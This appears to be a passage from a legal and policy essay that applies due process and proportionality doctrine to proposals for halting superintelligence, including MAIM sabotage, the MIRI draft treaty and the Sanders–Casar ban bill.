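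Covert sabotage may still lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hidden attacks also carry a danger of their own, described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A government that does not know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation that it wrongly expects to win. Stuxnet did not lead to war, but American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on United States banks that many analysts saw as retaliation. The record suggests that secrecy often makes retaliation milder, which is a real advantage over bombing, but a small risk of war does not give a state the right to commit sabotage.

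### Whether sabotage could follow known rules

MAIM would come closer to lawful force if states could tell in advance what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the main red line. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. Wildeford and Delaney answer that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could automate its research gradually, with no single step that clearly justified sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already show the first stages of AI accelerating AI research. If they are right, much ordinary commercial work is close to the red line.

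Other states must also be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI considers the proposal circular because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A government that regards automated research as ordinary business will see sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

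Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use deliberately open terms such as "reasonable". But courts decide disputes over those terms in public and give reasons, so people can learn from earlier cases what "reasonable" means. A government that denies its sabotage publishes no reasons, so other developers learn little about what would provoke it.

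Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if communication fails, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But a state that learns of a rule only when it is punished has had no notice of it, which violates Fuller's requirement that officials publish their rules. They are more persuasive when they describe the stable form of MAIM they hope states will reach, with regular talks about red lines, inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips. States could follow known rules under such a system, but it would depend far less on secrecy and look much more like an arms control agreement.

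MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. If a government published a numerical limit on computing power, its rivals would know how to stay within it. A rival accused of breaking that limit would still need somewhere to contest the accusation before the sabotage began.

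## Due process for those who are restricted or accused

Governments can charge the wrong researcher or shut down a harmless data centre, and due process gives the people affected a fair chance to show the mistake. The idea goes back at least to Magna Carta in 1215, in which King John of England promised to imprison no free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or the law of the land. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process.

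### What due process demands

Suppose a regulator accuses a company of training a model above a legal limit. The company must have been able to find out the limit before training. The regulator must tell the company which training run it objects to, disclose its evidence and listen to the reply. Someone with no stake in the result must then decide. If the regulator was wrong, the company needs a remedy, such as an end to any order against it and compensation for its losses.

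These procedures make mistakes less likely, especially when the evidence is technical and the accused holds the best records. Officials also owe the accused an explanation, which is a reason to follow the procedures even when guilt is obvious.

A government can make a general rule without hearing everyone it affects. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear property owners before charging them for paving a particular street. Seven years later it let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40% without hearing each owner. The judges thought hearing everyone would make government impossible, and that people affected by a general rule can protect themselves through politics. A legislature could likewise cap training runs without hearing every developer, but a regulator that orders one company to stop must hear that company.

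### Acting first and holding the hearing later

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes, and when, with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
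3. The government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Doctors' reports settle most disability cases, and he could still get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

In an emergency, the government may act before any hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten and planned to destroy. The Supreme Court allowed this because rotten food remains dangerous while its owner contests the decision. The owner could sue for damages afterwards, and the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court hearing that suit.

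*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a more careful scheme, under which federal inspectors could immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The law specified what inspectors should look for. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days, and the closure order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing.

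#### A data centre switched off tonight

Suppose an inspector finds signs of an illegal training run and orders the data centre to switch off tonight, with a hearing next week. If the site has 10,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, a week's closure costs about $5 million in lost rent. Its customers may lose more, particularly if one of them is a hospital. Money can make up for most of these losses, serious as they are.

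The risk of error could be high. Heavy power use may suggest that an operator's chips are training a model, but it does not show what kind of model. The operator's logs could settle the question in an hour, so even a short conversation with the operator would be a valuable safeguard.

Even if officials expect hundreds of millions of deaths, the *Mathews* test concerns the burden of the additional safeguard, which here is the extra danger that arises while the hearing takes place. If the training run has three months left, waiting a week adds very little danger, and the hearing should come first. Officials have to act tonight if the run could finish tonight and produce something that nobody can take back. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court did not treat national security as decisive by itself. It applied the *Mathews* test to an American citizen held as an enemy combatant, and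 a majority of the justices agreed that he was entitled to challenge the government's case before a neutral decision-maker.

Even if officials must act tonight, they have time to provide some protection. The inspector could telephone a judge, as police do for urgent warrants, and give the operator an hour to produce its logs. The order could stop the training run while leaving the hospital's records online, and let the company save the partly trained model so that training could resume if the company won. At the hearing, the regulator should have to prove its case, and the order should lapse if the hearing is not held on time. A right to compensation for mistaken orders would give officials a reason to check their facts.

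The hearing must also address a question that a court can answer. A Chicago court could determine whether the poultry was rotten. No court could determine in a week whether a half-trained model would have escaped human control, but it could determine whether the training run exceeded a published limit. Emergency powers over AI therefore depend on rules clear enough for both the operator and the judge to apply.

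### Rules clear enough to obey

American courts strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, guess how risky it was and then decide how much risk was too much.

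A law against superintelligence could easily have the same fault. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, offer two definitions of what it would ban:

- AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
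- AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition includes systems that are merely as good as people, and "broad range" could mean ten tasks or a thousand. The second is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to test for it safely.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

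#### Precursor traits

The hardest part of the bill to apply is its ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one that involves hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company.

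Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, companies would face a "corporate death penalty" of forced closure and legal dissolution. The criminal penalties cover both reckless and deliberate violations.

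Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research that builds smarter AI, and concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems leading companies are developing now. This objection is about breadth, not vagueness. If everyone agrees that today's strongest models have a listed trait, their developers know the bill covers them, however harsh it is. The bill is vague about weaker systems. Many chatbots can bluff in a card game, and a programmer's assistant that suggests a faster way to train small models does accelerate AI research. A prosecutor would have to decide how much deception or acceleration is enough, as judges did under the law in *Johnson*.

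The sponsors' public arguments are mostly about why the government should act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop companies building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. These are good reasons for a law, but a small developer could not learn from them which systems would be illegal. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wants "a more measured approach".

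The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would address only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower bill could be clearer, but its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the current bill uses the term once without defining it.

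The proposed department could clarify much of what the bill leaves unclear. It could publish the tests it will use for each trait and the score that makes a system illegal. It could also answer developers' questions in writing and promise not to prosecute anyone who relied on the answer, as tax authorities often do. Since the bill bans possession, companies would need time to dispose of models they already held lawfully.

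#### Research categories that officials can redraw

The MIRI draft agreement sets its training limits in numbers, so a developer can usually calculate whether a training run is legal. Research is harder to measure. Article VIII restricts improvements to general training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation needed to build it. It also restricts research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and training methods designed to work outside monitored facilities. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis or climate models, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

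International officials in a Research Controls division sort restricted research into a "controlled" category, which they monitor, and a "prohibited" one. They can change the categories and the line between them, and the head of the technical body can use the 30-day emergency power to do so immediately. A doctoral student's legal thesis topic could therefore become prohibited within a day.

Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because they aim to slow research as well as ban large training runs, and they cannot list every future discovery in advance. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a result that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the threshold for requiring approval. A ban on large training runs alone would then stop very little.

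The draft does provide some notice. Each country must set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the boundary and tells them what the categories are. Researchers may ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change a category, and they can report an accidental discovery through a secure channel. But the draft sets no deadline for answering researchers, does not protect someone who relies on the answer, and does not promise immunity to someone who reports an accidental discovery. Drafters could add all three protections, and could also bar punishing individuals under a new category until officials have published it.

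### Research that is secret from the start

Limits on research also restrict speech. Article VIII forbids parties to share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts all information about making nuclear weapons unless officials release it. This "born secret" doctrine covers even a weapon design that a private citizen works out at home from published physics.

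The government tried to enforce the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and that the right to publish would then be moot. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence research could use the same argument almost word for word.

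The case also shows how secrecy weakens a hearing. The government filed much of its evidence in secret, so the editors could not read all of it, though their lawyers had clearances. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union later found detailed reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still open.

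Warren's fear has not come true, partly because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. An algorithm needs only chips, which many people already own. That makes secrecy more valuable for some AI discoveries than for a sketch of a bomb. But secrecy is also harder to enforce in AI, because weapon designers work in a few guarded laboratories, while around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

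American law sets procedures for government review of material before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof there. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish encryption software. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

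A licensing system based on Article VIII would have the same defects. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, another of the drafters' precedents, would be a better model. It allows officials to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, but each order normally lasts a year unless they renew it, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Under a similar system, a researcher whose discovery could really help someone build a superintelligence would still have to keep it secret, but officials would have to justify the restriction every year.

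### Evidence and inspections

Article II of the MIRI draft agreement presumes that developers who break the training limits are trying to build a superintelligence, and they have no way to rebut this presumption. It would apply even to a university laboratory that miscounted its operations and went slightly over the limit.

The presumption becomes dangerous for individuals if a parliament copies it into criminal law. American courts would probably refuse to apply it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because jurors might have thought the law required them to presume the defendant's intent. A parliament could avoid the problem by making it a minor offence to exceed the limit for any reason, and reserving long sentences for cases where prosecutors prove that the defendant was trying to build a superintelligence.

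Article IX of the MIRI draft agreement leaves punishment to each country. Penalties must match the severity of the violation and be strong enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues think penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that parties consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft sets no minimum standard for trials, which could differ widely between countries. An American defendant can demand a jury, while Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, guarantees a fair trial and an appeal, but China, which signed it in 1998, has never ratified it. The agreement could make those guarantees a condition of punishing anyone under it.

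Article IX also allows American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The researcher's own government "may" oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but does not have to. The draft does not mention a lawyer or a right to remain silent. A Brazilian engineer could face questions from two foreign governments, whose reports would go to the Executive Council. Officials may also monitor researchers' employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

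Article X gives informants far more protection than the people they accuse. Informants may report anonymously, and employers and governments may not retaliate against them or enforce confidentiality contracts to silence them. Parties must also offer them and their families asylum. These rules are sensible because exposing a secret project could be dangerous. But an anonymous report may also come from a rival or a resentful colleague, and the draft gives the accused no right to see even a summary of it. An independent official could question the informant privately and tell the accused the substance of the allegation.

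#### Access within 24 hours

Under Article X, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. An inspection requires only "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, which is a low bar, but several limits reduce the risk of abuse. The Council must agree unanimously, the inspected country must approve the inspectors, and no country faces more than 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors may share only information relevant to the agreement.

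Most of these limits protect governments. The owner of the building has no right under the MIRI draft agreement to object or to have a court check the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections, gives a country up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside. It also lets the country take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property. American legislation therefore requires a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can issue a warrant within 24 hours, so the draft could add a similar clause without giving a suspect much time to hide its chips. The unanimity requirement creates a different unfairness, because only the United States and China can block inspections of their own sites.

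### Who judges

Any party can accuse another under Article XI. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI develops quickly, and they think it might have to be shorter still. Five days is enough to say who owns a building and how many chips it contains, but it may be too short for a small country to examine months of computer logs. The rule would work better if an incomplete first answer did not count against the accused country.

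An accuser who is not satisfied with the explanation can take the dispute to the Executive Council. The Council may ask its technical body for documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it has the same options as for a misused Protective Action, which range from extra monitoring to recommending force. The draft does not specify the standard of proof, whether the accused country may attend the sessions or see the evidence, or how soon the Council must decide. It also does not provide for an appeal.

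The Council also makes the rules it applies and approves the inspections that supply its evidence. English judges objected to this kind of arrangement in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). The College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without its licence, and it kept half of such fines. Edward Coke, the chief justice, held that the College could not judge a case to which it was a party. The United States and China would not collect fines, but they would judge countries that compete with their own AI companies. An independent panel could decide whether a violation had occurred and leave the Council to choose the response.

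Individuals and companies have no standing under Article XI, which is open only to states. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to train a medium-sized model, which needs approval. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing, and either can refuse without giving reasons. To challenge a refusal, the company would have to persuade Kenya's government to complain to a Council made up of the same two countries. Kenyan courts could review a penalty under Kenyan law, but they could not make international officials approve the run or redraw a research category, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts.

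### Kadi and the Security Council's blacklist

The UN Security Council once ran a system much like this, and courts and governments pressed the Council to change it. In October 2001 its sanctions committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union passed a regulation to do so. Nobody told Kadi the evidence against him or gave him a hearing, and he could not appeal to the committee himself.

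Kadi sued the EU's institutions. A lower court ruled against him in 2005 because it thought that judging the regulation would mean judging the Security Council. The European Court of Justice disagreed in 2008, saying it was reviewing only the EU's own law, which had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out a UN decision. The court accepted that officials could freeze assets without warning, since Kadi might otherwise have moved his money, but said they should have given him their reasons soon afterwards and let him answer. American courts reason similarly about emergency seizures.

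The court left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct their procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and relisted him, and he sued again. In 2013 the court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is supported by enough evidence, and found that none of those against Kadi was. If officials want to keep evidence secret, the court has to see it and decide whether secrecy is justified.

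These rulings were a problem for the Security Council, because its sanctions work only if countries apply them. In 2006 it had created an office to receive requests for removal, but that office only passed them on. In December 2009 it established an independent Ombudsperson, and Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the case with the person on the list and reports to the sanctions committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days, unless every member of the committee votes to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. Most of the cases completed in the office's first decade ended in removal, which suggests that many names on the list did not belong there, or no longer did.

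The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson. This process was better than what he had faced in 2001, but still weaker than a court. The Ombudsperson cannot award compensation or force governments to share intelligence, and the office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Kadi had waited eleven years. An AI company with frozen assets or idle chips would probably go bankrupt long before then, so a similar office for AI would need deadlines of weeks.

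The 2011 voting rule would also need some adjustment. If the MIRI draft agreement's Council adopted it, a restriction on a named researcher would end after a successful review unless both the United States and China voted to keep it. That would protect a Brazilian or a Kenyan from a restriction that only one of the two countries supported. But either country could also end restrictions on its own scientists, whatever they had done, and those scientists are the people most able to build a superintelligence. The agreement could prevent this by letting an independent panel make the final decision.

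## Proportionality when the claimed harm is extinction

A government can give every accused researcher a fair hearing and still enforce a rule that does more harm than good. Due process guards against mistakes in applying a rule, while proportionality is a test of whether the rule itself achieves enough to justify the burden on the people it restricts. The threat of extinction makes this test harder to apply, because a large enough harm can seem to justify any measure.

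### The four steps

Proportionality began as a standard in German administrative law and later spread to courts across Europe and the Commonwealth. Lord Reed's *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026), a lecture by the president of the UK Supreme Court, sets out the four questions that British judges ask:

1. Proper aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
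2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that aim?
3. Necessity: could a milder measure achieve the aim about as well?
4. Balance: does the harm to people's rights outweigh what the measure is likely to contribute to the aim?

Few measures fail on suitability, since most advance their aim at least a little. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives a rare exception from Germany, where a law made falconers pass a shooting exam although they do not hunt with guns. More measures fail on necessity. German lawmakers once banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, in case shoppers took them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.

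The fourth step matters because a measure can be the mildest way to achieve its aim and still do too much harm. Reed cites Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who observed that the first three steps all start from the law's purpose and only the last takes full account of the law's effects on people.

Judges reach these questions only after finding that a measure has a legal basis. They give governments more latitude on national security and look at how carefully a parliament considered the issue. A parliament that had heard from both sceptics and people who fear extinction could therefore defend a ban more easily than one that passed it overnight.

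The test sometimes permits harsh treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, Sales and Rose (2025) applied the four steps to British sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Ministers had frozen the worldwide assets of the businessman Eugene Shvidler under a law that does not require them to allege any wrongdoing. A majority of the Supreme Court upheld the freeze. A scientist whose career ended because of a research ban would likewise be innocent but restricted for the sake of a larger aim.

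### Proportionality in war

In the law on armed force, proportionality refers to two tests. The first allows a state defending itself to use only as much force as it needs to stop the attack. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken this rule in 1988, when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody. The second test prohibits excessive civilian harm and applies to each attack during a conflict. A state could therefore have good grounds for going to war and still carry out a disproportionate attack.

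An airstrike on a data centre would have to pass both tests. The engineers inside probably could not rely on the four-step test, which mainly protects people from governments that have authority over them. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a Belgrade television station, because the victims had not been within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. The four-step test is still a useful moral test of an airstrike, but passing it would not make the strike lawful.

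### Alexy's weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standard for the fourth step, and that weighing rights against other goals robs them of their force. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, answered that balancing has a rational structure. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expresses this structure as a formula:

W = (I1 × W1 × R1) / (I2 × W2 × R2)

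The numerator here describes the danger, and the denominator describes the right that the measure restricts. Alexy puts the restricted right in the numerator, so his ratios are the inverse of the ones below.

- I stands for interference. I2 is how severely the measure would affect the right, and I1 is how severely people would suffer without the measure. Alexy grades each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
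- W1 and W2 are abstract weights, meaning how much each value matters apart from the particular case. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
- R stands for the reliability of the evidence for each effect. It is 1 if the evidence is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible, and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

The danger justifies the measure if the result, W, is above 1, and the right prevails if W is below 1. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) illustrates the grades with tobacco. A health warning on a packet interferes only lightly with a manufacturer's freedom, while the health risks of smoking are serious, so the ratio is 4 and the case is easy. Alexy would count a total ban on tobacco as a serious interference.

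Suppose a parliament wants to ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Extinction is plainly serious, so I1 is 4. The ban might count as moderate, because scientists could still do applied work, so I2 is 2. Nobody doubts that the ban would restrict research, so R2 is 1. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel, and the result depends on the evidence for the danger:

- If the danger is merely not evidently false, W = (4 × 1/4) / 2 = 0.5, and the ban fails.
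- If the danger is plausible, W = (4 × 1/2) / 2 = 1, and the legislature may choose.
- If the evidence is reliable, W = (4 × 1) / 2 = 2, and the ban passes.

Alexy's analysis of a German case on cannabis matches the middle result. The Constitutional Court found lawmakers' beliefs about the drug's dangers only "maintainable", which counts as 1/2 in Alexy's formula, but upheld the prohibition. Alexy infers that the prohibition was at most a moderate interference with liberty, because the court would have struck down a serious one. He works backwards from the verdict to the grade, so the formula explains a decision that the judges reached without it. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that his theory represents the German court's practice at all.

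Alexy accepts that the numbers stand for judgements that someone has to defend in words. A scientist whose life's work became illegal could cite the tobacco example to argue that a total ban is a serious interference, not a moderate one. The three ratios would then fall to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Reliability is also different from probability. A weather service with a century of records can reliably say that a town has a 10% chance of flooding. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the same figure for the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, but Cremer and Kemp quote him calling the case for this risk "clearly speculative". The weather service's estimate deserves a much higher grade for reliability.

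### Astronomical stakes

Alexy's scale stops at 4, but Bostrom's reasoning about future generations puts no upper limit on the harm. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could still be born even if humanity never leaves Earth. If the deaths of the eight billion people now alive score 4, losing 10^16 future people is 1.25 million times worse and scores 5 million.

With that number in the formula, the research ban's score on the weakest evidence rises from 0.5 to 625,000. Even a measure with the harshest grade would pass if the evidence for the danger had a reliability of one in a million, since 5,000,000 × 0.000001 / 4 = 1.25. Because the harm is so large, almost any measure that might help would pass, regardless of the rights of the people it harmed.

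Leaving out future people does not solve the problem, because the weight of the harm still grows with the number of deaths, without an upper limit. Smoking kills more than 100,000 people a year in Germany, and Alexy grades its health risks as serious. If 100,000 deaths count as 4, eight billion deaths count as 320,000, which is enough to outweigh any ordinary right.

Cremer and Kemp fear that such reasoning would set off a "stomp reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. They say, for example, that fear of sudden nuclear war helped justify letting an American president launch nuclear weapons alone. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after controlling for each disaster's severity and size. That study is weaker evidence than the nuclear example, because governments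 may use more powers when a disaster is already going badly.

### Answers to swamping

#### Scales with an upper limit

Alexy thinks legal scales have to be crude, because judges must be able to understand a grade in order to justify it. He accepts a scale of nine grades, from very trivial to very serious, but thinks dividing it further would produce grades such as "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody could apply. On this scale, extinction can score no higher than "very serious".

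The number of grades still affects the result. On the nine-grade scale, each grade is worth twice the one below, so the values run from 1 to 256. Extinction scores 256 and a research ban in the middle of the scale scores 16. With reliability at 1/4, the ratio is 4, so a ban that failed on the three-grade scale passes easily. Judges could correct this by dividing reliability into nine grades as well, from 1 down to 1/256. A middle grade of 1/16 would then bring the ratio down to 1.

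A more basic fault of a scale with an upper limit is that it gives very different harms the same grade. The Constitutional Court once held that a satirical magazine had seriously harmed a paraplegic army officer by calling him a "cripple". On the three-grade scale, that insult scores 4, the same as extinction. Giving life a higher abstract weight would distinguish the insult from extinction, but one death would still score the same as eight billion.

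Defenders of the limit can reply that the grades measure how far a government may go, not how much people stand to lose. Officials who want more power often estimate the danger themselves, so limiting what their estimate can justify protects everyone else. Courts can also give a danger more weight over time without giving it automatic priority. In a 2021 ruling on climate change, German judges said that the duty to act gains weight as warming worsens but never takes absolute precedence. Germanwatch, an environmental group, quotes their warning that even serious infringements of freedom may become proportionate later.

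#### Rights that nobody may balance

Some rights may not be subject to balancing at all. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, allows no exception to its ban on torture. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to crash it into people. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the law down.

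The judges held that a state which kills passengers to save people on the ground treats those passengers as mere objects. They rejected the arguments that passengers accept this risk when they board and that they would die anyway. The judges said a life deserves the same protection however little of it remains. They also noted that ministers would have to decide within minutes, often without knowing what was happening on board.

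The court took a different view of a plane carrying only hijackers, who could save themselves at any time by landing. It tested the use of force against them for suitability, necessity and balance, and found it proportionate. The whole law was still void, because the federal government had no power to make it.

Technicians on a night shift at a data centre, and the people who live next door, are more like the passengers than the hijackers. Striking an empty building after a public warning would largely avoid this objection. The warning would also give a developer the chance to prove that a project is harmless, just as a pilot under suspicion can do by landing.

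The judges left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community if an attack aimed to destroy it. Extinction would be worse than anything they had in mind. But they were discussing deliberate attacks, and AI developers do not intend to destroy anyone.

#### Stronger evidence for harsher measures

Alexy also holds that more severe measures require a more certain factual basis. The formula already has this effect as long as the scale has an upper limit. A danger graded 4 can justify a light measure on weak evidence, but a serious measure only on reliable evidence.

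European judges apply a similar idea to precautionary measures. In 2002 they upheld a ban on a Pfizer antibiotic in animal feed, which officials feared would breed resistant bacteria. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's case law, officials may act without conclusive evidence of a danger, but not on a "purely hypothetical" one. Cremer and Kemp want a comparable plausibility threshold in the study of existential risk. They recall a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal multiplies the tiny probability that the stranger is telling the truth by the enormous reward, he has to hand over the wallet.

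Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, warns against relying on tiny probabilities to dismiss a danger. Suppose someone argues that the risk of extinction is one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason to investigate dangers that seem remote, but it does not show which measures would help.

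The effects of the measures are as uncertain as the harm they are meant to prevent. An airstrike might start a nuclear war, and a long ban might delay a technology that would have prevented some other catastrophe. If both sides of the proportionality calculation contain astronomical numbers, those numbers largely cancel, and the answer depends on which remote possibility is more likely, for which nobody has reliable evidence.

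#### Suitability and necessity

High stakes do not justify a measure that does not work. The case that established the British four-step test illustrates this. In 2009 the Treasury shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of London's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court accepted that the aim was vital, but in 2013 a majority ruled for the bank because the Treasury could not justify singling it out when other Iranian banks posed the same problem.

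The suitability requirement applies however high the stakes are, though it is easy to meet. The necessity requirement constrains less as the stakes rise, because a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works about as well, and small differences in effectiveness matter more when more is at stake. Suppose a licensing system would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, and a research ban would cut it to 1%. The extra percentage point represents 80 million expected deaths, so few judges would call licensing an adequate substitute for the ban.

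Dropping the fourth step, balancing, would therefore make swamping worse. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* considers several alternatives to balancing, including a version of proportionality without that step. Under this version, a government could justify the harshest measure available by showing that it was slightly more effective than the next harshest.

### When a limit forbids the rescue

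All of these answers except the rule against ineffective measures could forbid the only measure that would save everyone. A judge might reject a necessary research ban because the evidence was merely plausible, or a minister might refuse to bomb a laboratory because a cleaner was inside. If everyone then died, the government's respect for their rights would do little to make up for it.

Many philosophers who believe in such rights think they can be overridden. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that on this moderate view, even the most serious moral constraint yields when the stakes are high enough. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two prominent advocates of giving priority to the far future, are more cautious. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that the duty they defend applies only where there are "no serious side-constraints".

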